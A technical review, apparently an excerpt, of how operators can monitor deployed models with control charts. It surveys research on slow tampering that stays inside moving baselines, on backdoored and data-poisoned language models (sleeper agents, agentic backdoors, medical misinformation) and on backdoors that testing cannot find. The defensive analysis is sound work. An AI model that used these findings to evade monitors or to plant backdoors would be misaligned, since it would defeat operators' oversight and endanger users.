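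A steady rise is even harder to see. A baseline that averages the last *w* cases lags about half a window behind the present, so the gap between it and the current error rate settles at *bw*/2. For a rise of one point per 100,000 answers, the gap is 0.06 points, while chance alone moves a month's average by about 0.2 points. After two years the error rate would have risen from 5% to 7.9%, but the gap would still be 0.06 points.

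CUSUM adds up small deviations, but it has the same problem. Helm and colleagues point out that the problem lies in the reference and affects any statistic built on it. Once the window has absorbed the shift, new deviations have their normal distribution again, so the sum keeps only what it gained before then. For a slow rise it may gain nothing, because the allowance that CUSUM subtracts from each deviation can be larger than the gap between the current level and the reference.

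### Drift detectors that choose their own window

Machine-learning engineers call a change in the relation between inputs and right answers concept drift, and have developed their own detectors for it. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, keeps a running error rate and compares it with the lowest rate since the last reset. *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift* (2021) describes it as the first drift detector with separate warning and drift levels. A slow decline in accuracy cannot raise the lowest rate, so DDM's baseline does not drift with the model's performance. But the running error rate includes every case since the last reset, so a long good record dilutes recent errors.

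Other detectors compare two windows of data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may miss gradual change. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) adjusts the window size automatically. It keeps a window of recent results and tries different splits into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it signals drift and discards the older part.

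Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested ADWIN as a trigger for retraining a simple classifier. In simulated streams of 10,000 cases, the right answers changed halfway through, either at once or gradually over 1,000 cases. Each policy was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. When the change was gradual and the model was frozen between retrainings, the classifier's accuracy after the change was 55.2% with ADWIN, 71.2% with a fixed retraining schedule that ignored the error rate, and 50.1% with no retraining.

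The settings explain much of this result. Dasari used a window of 500 cases and a confidence parameter of 0.002. With those settings, ADWIN's inequality requires the error rates of two 250-case halves to differ by at least 17 percentage points before it signals a change. The gradual change raised the frozen model's error rate by about 26 points over 1,000 cases, so adjacent halves differed by only six or seven points. The result applies mainly to short windows, because ADWIN's original design lets the window grow for as long as it finds no change and would eventually detect a lasting rise.

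ADWIN also triggered no retraining in 27 gradual-drift configurations where the model learned from every case. But in that mode, accuracy after the change was about 77% under every policy, including no retraining, so a detector had little to find.

Dasari's test of a fixed threshold shows the opposite problem. The policy retrained whenever the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%, and with a frozen model it used 66–77% of its budget before the change. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and an average over 200 cases has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. Thresholds set against a fixed baseline need to allow for this noise.

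### Deliberate slow change

Security researchers studied slow manipulation of moving baselines long before language models. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes a detector that flags network traffic too far from the average of past traffic and updates that average with the traffic it accepts. An attacker who can send traffic may gradually pull the average toward traffic the detector should reject.

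The effort this takes depends on how much past data the detector keeps. Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006 that if the detector keeps all past data, the number of points an attacker must inject grows exponentially with the distance the average has to move. But such a detector adapts slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov found that with a finite window, the number grows only linearly with that distance. They also proved that the attacker's total gain can be capped by external limits, such as limits on the share of traffic the attacker controls or on the false alarms the attack causes. Experiments with real web traffic agreed with their bounds.

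Helm and colleagues studied the same problem by simulating five language-model agents that learn from one another. Each agent ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and had its own memory of questions and answers. There were 50 questions, 40 of which had permanent answers. The right answers to the other ten changed occasionally, like the answer to a question about the weather, and most agents could learn the current answer only by asking another agent. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on these ten questions.

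The monitor measured how much the agents' answers differed between points in time, not their accuracy, and summarized the group's state at each step as a single number. The researchers then applied Shewhart limits to that number. Fixed limits, set from steps 100 to 300, produced repeated false alarms as the agents continued to learn. Limits re-estimated from the previous 200 steps adjusted as the group changed, and the number mostly stayed inside them.

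Next, one agent began giving the others a fixed phrase instead of the answers in its memory. It increased how often it did this either quickly or slowly, up to the same final frequency. The fast switch caused several alarms in a row, and the other agents' accuracy fell sharply, then partly recovered. During the slow switch, the moving limits rose with the group's number, which stayed mostly within them. Accuracy declined gradually and settled at a lower level.

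To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran 100 simulations each with no attack, the fast attack and the slow attack. Running a language model hundreds of times was too expensive, so they replaced it with a simple program that looks up stored answers. When the program retrieves the planted phrase, it repeats the phrase 80% of the time, about as often as the real model did. The fast attack produced clear spikes in alarms with limits at 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. The slow attack produced fewer alarms at every limit, and at 5 standard deviations its alarm rate was almost the same as with no attack.

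Larger simulations gave mixed results. In one set of runs with 100,000 agents, 100 defectors spread the phrase to 57% of the others, and the chart alarmed no more often than in matched runs without defectors. With only 50 questions, a single defector spread the phrase to every agent in groups of all sizes, but in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose to 1.4 to 1.8 times normal. An operator would need many alarms, or a clean system for comparison, to notice an increase of that size.

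### The learning-security tradeoff

Helm and colleagues prove that a moving baseline has this weakness for any window and limits. If enough agents take part, a slow enough change can shift the group's behavior by any chosen amount up to a ceiling, while keeping the chance of an alarm at each step as close as desired to the false-alarm rate. Because the guarantee applies to each step separately, it doesn't rule out a small excess of alarms over the whole period, like the one in the larger simulations.

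The researchers call the wider problem the learning-security tradeoff. An operator wants a monitor that accepts legitimate learning and detects slow tampering. A moving baseline accepts legitimate learning, but the proof shows that it can also miss tampering. The proof also shows that a fixed baseline raises false alarms when legitimate learning moves the statistic beyond its limits. The paper states that a fixed baseline detects tampering, but the proof doesn't cover this, and the researchers ran their attacks only against moving limits. The ramp calculation above supports the claim about detection for a lasting change that moves the metric in an otherwise stable system.

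Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. Nobody has proved this. The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that measures only changes in behavior, because learning and tampering could change behavior in the same way.

An accuracy chart has more information than a chart of behavior alone, because someone has checked the answers. When the right answer changes and the assistant learns it, its behavior changes but its error rate doesn't have to. The operator can therefore accept this kind of learning without moving the baseline, provided that the graders know the current answers. In the simulated slow attack, the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low, which a fixed accuracy baseline can detect. Changes in traffic still move accuracy for harmless reasons, so there is still a tradeoff between a fixed and a moving baseline,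 though a milder one.

The theorem's assumptions also limit what it shows about real systems. It assumes that observations in normal operation are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If that were true, the operator would have no reason to use a moving baseline. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails even in their own simulation, and they expect the result to extend to some kinds of dependent data. They also assume that the monitored number responds to defection in a regular way, without deriving this from the agents' dynamics. The argument that a window eventually fills with faulty cases requires much weaker assumptions, so moving baselines probably have the same basic weakness on real data, though the exact probabilities may differ.

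Another limitation is that the monitored number was fitted to all steps at once, including later ones, so a live operator could not have drawn the same chart. Live use would require a fixed reference period, and an attacker active in that period could influence every later measurement. Daily accuracy doesn't depend on later data, but its baseline is also unreliable if the operator sets it while a fault is present.

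### Keeping an old reference

An operator can run a fixed chart beside the moving one, using the moving chart to look for sudden changes and the fixed chart to track the total distance from the original performance. The fixed chart can have wide limits, such as one percentage point above the original error rate, so that traffic changes don't set it off constantly. A month's average over 12,000 graded answers has a standard error of 0.2 points, so it will reveal a rise well beyond that limit, however slowly it happened. But a complete failure on a slice that is 0.1% of traffic raises the overall error rate by only 0.09 points, so it could persist indefinitely without reaching the limit.

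**A frozen version of the model.** The operator can also keep an old version and give it the same questions as the current one. A change in traffic then affects both, so the difference between their error rates mostly reflects changes in the model. This difference is also less noisy than the current version's error rate alone. If the two versions normally differ in correctness on 1% of questions, the difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points per question, compared with 21.8 for a single grade at a 5% error rate. A small rise in the error rate then gives nearly five times as much evidence per question.

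The frozen version has to include everything that could change. If both versions read the same live documents, deleting the page on shingles damages both, and comparing them won't reveal the damage. The frozen version also becomes outdated as the right answers change, so when the two versions disagree, someone has to check whether the current one has improved.

Operators who reach a model through a provider's interface may be unable to freeze it. Providers offer endpoints with a fixed version name, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) warns that providers may still change the software, hardware or model behind that name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses whether an endpoint still has the configuration that someone evaluated earlier under the same name.

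An operator can save the old model's answers and compare new ones with them. The system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) keeps using the same prompts after it detects a change. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts for which a particular model gives two possible next words almost equal probability. These prompts are very sensitive to changes, and the method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only outputs. But the fingerprinting paper notes that the operator may have to find new prompts after a change, which would break the link to the original reference.

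Under one policy, an operator re-estimates the baseline only after the developer ships an update and reviewers approve it. This prevents a fault from becoming part of the baseline simply because time has passed, but quality can still decline over a series of approved updates.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated that decline, which drug regulators call bio-creep. The simulated reviewers judged models on sensitivity and specificity and tolerated a loss of up to five percentage points in one measure if the other improved. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points in one measure and gained 1.25 in the other, alternating between the two. Every update was therefore acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after two updates the model was 1.25 points worse on both measures. When reviewers compared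 each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up well below their starting values.

Comparing updates only with the original model lets a model lose most of its gains and still pass. In another simulation, where updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and better, this policy performed about as badly as approving every update. Two policies that required an update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version controlled bio-creep, though they were somewhat stricter than necessary when updates were mostly good. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance in the alternating case. Feng and colleagues assumed a constant patient population for these guarantees, and they warn that control becomes extremely difficult if the ranking of the models changes often.

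The same risk applies to statistics that compare only consecutive versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures the share of requests on which consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or passing the request to a person. If each of 20 updates changes 1% of outcomes, every comparison shows 1%, whether the changes cancel out or add up to 20%. The framework also tests each update on a persistent set of requests and a fresh one, so an operator who saves the first version's results on the persistent set can measure the total change directly. The outcome statistic still misses changes in the content of an answer, which *RADE* leaves to separate scoring of correctness.

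## Experiments with backdoors that need a trigger

Since 2017, researchers have planted backdoors in test models and measured how the models behave with and without the trigger. The two results that matter most to an operator are how much a backdoor changes accuracy on clean inputs and how often the trigger occurs in live traffic.

A shift in clean accuracy can help an operator detect a backdoor only if monitoring began before the backdoor arrived, for example in an update. Otherwise, the baseline already includes any loss of clean accuracy.

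### Image classifiers that pass the acceptance test

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts it if it does well on the customer's own test images. This test measures clean accuracy.

The first task was reading handwritten digits, which an honestly trained network did with 99.5% accuracy. The researchers made 90 backdoored versions, each of which misread one digit as another when the image contained a small mark. On ordinary images, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell slightly. On marked images, every version gave the intended wrong digit more than 99.9% of the time.

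The backdoors had larger side effects on a harder task, sorting photographs of US traffic signs into three classes. Three backdoored versions of the model classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a sticker on it, with a different sticker for each version.

| | Honest network | Sticker 1 | Sticker 2 | Sticker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
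| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Attack success rate | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the second sticker lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs but only 2.9 points on average. Suppose it replaced the network without a backdoor in a system with one false alarm per million labelled images. By the small-shift formulas, the best chart on the overall error rate would need about 1,700 labelled images to detect the loss. A chart restricted to speed-limit signs, with the same false-alarm interval, would need fewer than 200 of those signs. For the first sticker, the overall chart would need about 17,000 images to detect the change. With the third sticker, average accuracy rose, so an overall chart designed to detect a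 decline would not detect the change.

Gu and colleagues trained one network per sticker, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs. Even if the drop in accuracy set off an alarm, the operator would learn only that the network had become worse at reading speed-limit signs, and could fix that without discovering that a sticker makes it misread stop signs.

They also retrained a backdoored US network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. It scored 74.9% on clean images, better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from one without the backdoor, but only 61.6% on images with the sticker. Strengthening the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images too. In the most extreme version, accuracy fell to 30.8% with the sticker and 59.4% on clean images, a loss that any acceptance test should detect.

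### Language models poisoned in pretraining

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by processing a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much of that text an attacker would have to control to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

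At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They measured the perplexity of the output, which is high when the words are improbable, as in gibberish. An increase of 50 already means visibly worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed low and flat throughout training. In the curves published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, it was under about 30 for the two largest model sizes. Monitoring text quality on ordinary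 prompts would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

A second experiment also tested accuracy, which perplexity doesn't measure. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Without the trigger, the model stayed in English at least as often as before. On eight standard accuracy tests, it scored between 1.0 percentage point below and 0.6 points above the original model. The one-point loss, on a test of logical reasoning, was smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the original model's published score on that test and its score when the researchers reran it.

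Some inputs containing a phrase that resembled the trigger also set off the backdoor at first, which would give an operator a few extra errors to notice. After further training on clean data, the backdoor responded almost only to the real trigger.

Large amounts of bad text do lower a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger share of the training text than backdoor studies do, without planting a backdoor. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

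$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

If this law could be extrapolated to much smaller shares, the general damage from 250 documents would tend to shrink as training sets grew, because they would make up a smaller share. Model size also matters. In the experiments, larger models had a higher *C*, which increases the damage, but also a higher *a*, which reduces it when the poisoned share is small.

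### When fine-tuning moves accuracy more than the backdoor

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage too, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In one version they examined closely, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't.

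This model did get worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers gave it 100 questions from each of three tests and compared it with the original model and with one fine-tuned without poison.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Physical common sense | 76% | 58% | 69% |

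If an operator replaced the original model with the poisoned one and graded its answers to questions like the easy science ones, a good chart would raise an alarm within about 50 answers. But the model fine-tuned without poison did even worse, so the alarm would reflect the effect of fine-tuning, and an investigator could explain it without suspecting a backdoor. Part of the drop in accuracy came from grading, because the fine-tuned models sometimes explained an answer instead of giving its letter.

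Comparing the backdoored fine-tuned model with the clean fine-tuned model isolates the backdoor, but an operator rarely has the clean one. The operator usually has only the old and new versions, which differ in everything the developer changed.

### Later training and more harmful behavior

Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviors in pretraining, gibberish and a change of language, that do little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more harmful behavior or larger models, and 13 billion parameters is far below the size of the leading commercial systems. The backdoors were also fragile. When the researchers fine-tuned the Pythia model to answer German prompts in English, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero.

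Hubinger and colleagues found more durable backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family and then applied standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models, and the backdoored models performed as well as ordinary ones. Normal behavior after safety training was therefore no evidence that the training had removed the backdoor.

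Later work found that whether a backdoor survives depends on the backdoor itself and on the training that follows. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. Across 115 experiments, one further round of fine-tuning by a defender who didn't know the trigger erased about 56% of the backdoors, and a second round removed nearly all the rest. When a model contained several backdoors, the first round erased only about 36%.

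With full fine-tuning, planting a backdoor left the model's success rate on ordinary tasks close to that of the original model, while one method of removing backdoors lowered it by about four percentage points. An operator monitoring accuracy could therefore miss the planting of a backdoor but get an alert when it was removed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behavior, in which the model downloads and runs an attacker's program when the trigger appears. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and used only clean data in later training, which taught the models to carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer.

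One kind of trigger was ordinary text already found on the target's computers. With the more effective of two poisoning methods, it succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A trigger made of characters that don't occur in normal text reached 10.5% in the largest model. These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. Monitoring usually records one attempt per case, so the rate on a monitoring chart would be lower, possibly by a factor of up to 32.

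On clean inputs, the poisoned and unpoisoned models behaved almost the same. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests with poisoning and 58.3% without. After all later training, the poisoned agents got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. The poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on the ordinary test set, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on the attack tasks with the trigger removed. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack succeeded more often as model size increased throughout their tests. However, their models were smaller than the largest that Souly and colleagues trained.

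Some backdoors also activate on inputs without the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested three older attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the planted response was a fixed hostile sentence. It appeared on 76–89% of inputs with the trigger and 9–18% of inputs without it. If ordinary traffic resembled those untriggered inputs, an assistant that is normally wrong 5% of the time would be wrong at least 13% of the time. A good chart would detect that within 200 graded answers, and users would probably complain sooner.

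### Triggers in live traffic

Once triggers appear in graded traffic, the dilution formula applies, with *s* as the share of graded cases that contain the trigger. The attack success rate largely determines *d*.

Suppose the medical assistant has a backdoor that makes it answer 95% of triggered questions incorrectly. If one question in a thousand contains the trigger, the signal is the same as for a complete failure on a 0.1% slice, and the best chart needs about 184,000 graded answers to detect it. If the backdoor works only 10% of the time, about one question in a hundred has to contain the trigger to produce the same signal.

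These signals are small compared with the side effects in some experiments. A trigger that nearly always works would have to appear in about 3% of traffic to lower the average by 2.9 points, the drop seen with the second traffic-sign sticker. An alarm soon after an update is therefore more likely to come from a general change in the model than from rare triggers.

How often a trigger occurs depends on the traffic, so it can change while the model stays the same. A trigger that is an unusual string appears only when somebody inserts it, so it may be absent throughout the reference period and appear later. A trigger made of ordinary text can be common in one organization's traffic and absent everywhere else.

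It therefore matters whose cases the average covers. Suppose a provider serves many customers with similar traffic, one customer accounts for a thousandth of it, and half of that customer's requests contain the trigger. The trigger then occurs in 0.05% of all requests. With γ = 1,000,000, the provider's overall chart would need about 350,000 graded answers to detect the fault, including about 350 from the affected customer. A chart of that customer's answers alone would need about 15.

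### Backdoors that testing cannot find

In the experiments, testers missed the backdoor because their inputs didn't contain the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases even a tester who searches for the trigger will fail.

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model by submitting applications of its choice and reading the decisions (black-box access). The theorem states that no efficient procedure with this access can distinguish the backdoored model from the original, or even find one application on which the two differ.

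The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, including digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input activates the backdoor only if it carries a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. With a long enough key, no realistic amount of testing would find an input that activates the backdoor.

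The theorem implies that ordinary data contains almost no inputs that activate the backdoor, because otherwise a tester could find one by sampling. The backdoored model is therefore as accurate as the original on ordinary inputs, and until someone uses the key, *D* is effectively zero for every metric computed from the model's outputs.

The theorem concerns a tester who lacks the key and has to choose the inputs. It doesn't show that a backdoor stays hidden while someone is using it, because a live monitor also receives the inputs that the key holder submits. If the bank later learns that an approved borrower has defaulted, it has a labelled error, and enough of these will show up in a chart of defaults. As with any narrow change, the remaining obstacles are that few cases are triggered and labels arrive late.

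The theorem also doesn't cover most backdoors that people plant in practice. It assumes that the attacker controls the whole model, whereas a poisoner controls only some of the training data. And it assumes that the tester can use only the model's inputs and outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this backdoor from someone who examines the model's internals.

Other constructions stay hidden even from a tester with white-box access, meaning access to the full weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger, since a white-box tester can also run every black-box test. But it applies to far fewer models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), these constructions require a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution.

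Researchers tried to remove this restriction in several 2026 papers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) deals with modern image classifiers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider networks with many layers, where the first layer is random and stays fixed during training and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. They prove that if the honest model is 99% accurate, the backdoored one is at least 99% − ε accurate, and that no test can tell them apart with an advantage above ε, however much computing power it uses. When the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, ε is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it is small only if *m* is much smaller than *n*.

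Their backdoor lets the key holder find a very different input that the model treats as almost identical to a given one. That could matter for a system that compares faces, but it falls far short of making a language model give bad medical advice. Other researchers have extended white-box undetectability to language models, using a cryptographic technique that disguises how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical.

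When an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, they label the poisoned examples according to a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. Kaneko proves that if the backdoor works on new inputs, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training procedure, because the procedure must have learned the rule from those labels. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. The proof assumes that the rule influences training only through the labels, so it doesn't apply to the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues.

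Experiments with four language models were consistent with the proof. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered the rule with 85–93% accuracy. With a hard rule taken from cryptography, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing on new inputs.

To use this result, a defender needs the model's weights and a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, neither of which an accuracy chart provides. In one test, Kaneko generated suitable examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers, which worked well for simple rules but often failed for the most complex ones. Otherwise, the examples have to come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

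## Experiments with poisoning aimed at one topic or task

Without using a trigger, an attacker can corrupt what a model learns about one topic, such as a vaccine, or how it performs one task, such as writing poems. Ordinary requests involving that topic or task then produce the planted behavior, so a random sample of graded traffic will include some affected cases. The poisoned training may also change the model's answers on other topics, and that side effect can show up in average accuracy even if the poisoned topic is rare.

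### Damage inside and outside the target

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured these two effects separately. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on the chosen group of inputs, and collateral damage is the rise on everything else. If the group makes up a share *s* of the monitored cases, and *T* and *C* stand for target and collateral damage, then:

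$$\text{rise in the average} = s\,T + (1-s)\,C$$

With *C* = 0, this is the dilution formula. For a small slice, slight collateral damage can raise the average error rate more than complete failure on the target does. If *T* is 90 percentage points and the slice is 0.1% of traffic, the target adds 0.09 points to the average error rate. Collateral damage of 0.1 points would more than double the total rise.

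Jagielski and colleagues poisoned classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 126 corrupted examples, they produced a 74% error rate on one group of images, while accuracy on the other images stayed similar to that of a clean model.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why the damage can stay inside one group. It analyzes an idealized learner whose answers about each group depend only on training examples from that group. If most of a group's labels are wrong, this learner gets the whole group wrong and its other answers don't change. Real models only approximate this, but the researchers expected larger models to come closer because they can memorize small groups separately. In 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, larger models were more vulnerable.

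Target damage also varies between groups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found a wide spread among subgroups of Adult, a standard census dataset. Gupta and colleagues found that a subgroup's size did not predict its vulnerability, although that study covered only simple linear classifiers. An operator therefore can't estimate *T* from how common a topic is. Collateral damage probably varies too, because the idealized learner confines damage to the target only when groups don't share training examples. Poisoning a topic that overlaps with many others should cause more collateral damage.

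### How much the targeted behavior changes

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested how few examples it takes to change a language model's behavior on one task. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task. The poisoned examples taught the models to work certain words, such as a year or the name of a Central American country, into creative writing.

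On a poem-writing task, the researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on each model and measured the share of poems that contained the planted word. With the most effective version, the share exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models, reaching 91.5% in one of them, and was 57.1% in the remaining model. Averaged over all models and versions, the share was 38.8% for poems and 22.0% and 12.3% for two story-writing tasks. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, the researchers found no consistent relation between model size and vulnerability.

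An accuracy chart might not register any of this, because a poem that mentions Guatemala isn't wrong.

The planted words also appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks, which Sun and colleagues call spillover. If graders counted each of these answers as an error, average accuracy would fall as much as if the model failed completely on about 0.5% of traffic. For an assistant that is normally wrong on 5% of questions, the best chart, set to one false alarm per million graded answers, would take about 19,000 graded answers to detect that drop. The highest spillover for any model and version was 6.6%, which the same chart would detect in about 270 graded answers.

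Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, planted behavior that graders would be more likely to mark as wrong. They fine-tuned models on summaries of 1,000 hospital discharge notes and tested them on summaries of another 200. The models decided whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which diagnostic tests to order. The poisoned training answers recommended against vaccination, or recommended a dangerous drug combination or unnecessary scans. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o made three of these recommendations.

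| Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The clean and poisoned models differ by 79 percentage points on the vaccine. If vaccine questions were 1% of traffic and nothing else changed, the average error rate would rise by about 0.8 points. This estimate assumes graders recognize the bad advice, which can be hard because the poisoned models also wrote plausible medical reasons for it. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish clean answers from poisoned ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would do far better on a balanced set, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly all the poisoned answers. An operator who relied on such a judge would see almost no rise in the error rate.

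Poisoning can also happen during pretraining, at much smaller doses. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Human reviewers then judged whether completions from models trained on the altered data were harmful. The smallest dose that significantly increased the share of harmful completions was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a model with 4 billion parameters trained on about 105 billion tokens.

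Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers' figure for vaccine misinformation at that dose, a modest 4.8% increase in harmful content. Suppose this means 4.8 percentage points, and the medical assistant's error rate on vaccine questions rises by the same amount, from its normal 5% to 9.8%. If those questions are 1% of traffic, the average error rate rises by only 0.048 points, and the best chart needs about 340,000 graded answers to detect the change. A chart of vaccine questions alone would need about 450 graded answers.

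### Choosing the model to compare with

All three studies report that standard benchmark scores barely changed. Whether this means *C* is close to zero depends on which model the researchers used for comparison.

Sun and colleagues tested all 12 models before and after poisoned fine-tuning, using one of the strongest versions of the attack. The benchmarks were MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of common-sense reasoning) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Across the 36 pairs of scores, scores changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point in either direction. The largest change was a 3.4-point gain. They concluded that the attack is invisible to standard evaluation.

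But these comparisons are with the original models, before any fine-tuning. The researchers count an attack as successful only if the model's quality is comparable to that of a model trained on clean data alone, yet they report no benchmark scores for such a model, even in the appendix. Each change therefore reflects both the 10 poisoned examples and the 1,000 ordinary ones. If ordinary fine-tuning raised a score by two points and poisoning lowered it by two, the comparison would show no change. The effect of ordinary fine-tuning can be large. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, the model fine-tuned on clean data lost more accuracy than the poisoned one.

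The changes in *PoisonForge* also differ by benchmark. On MMLU, nine of the 12 models scored lower after fine-tuning, and the average change was −0.4 points. On ARC-Challenge, nine scored higher, and the average change was +0.9 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least nine of 12 models would move in the same direction about 15% of the time, so neither pattern is strong evidence of an effect.

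One comparison in the appendix partly makes up for the missing control. Sun and colleagues trained most models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They also trained three models by adjusting all the parameters, and the attack's average success rate was only 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. The benchmark scores of these three models still changed by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 points for the LoRA versions. Scores can therefore change even when a model rarely shows the planted behavior. The difference between 0.4 and 0.8 doesn't isolate the effect of the poison, because the two methods also used different learning rates and may change a model by different amounts on clean data.

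Alber and colleagues compared the poisoned models with clean controls trained on uncorrupted text, and report that the two matched on medical and general benchmarks. How small a difference a benchmark can detect depends on its number of questions. HellaSwag has 10,042, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points if their errors are independent. For the 272 clinical-knowledge questions in MMLU, the standard error is about 4 points, so a loss of several points could pass as a match. At the 1.3-billion-parameter size, the researchers trained six poisoned models but only one clean one, so they couldn't measure how much clean training runs differ from each other.

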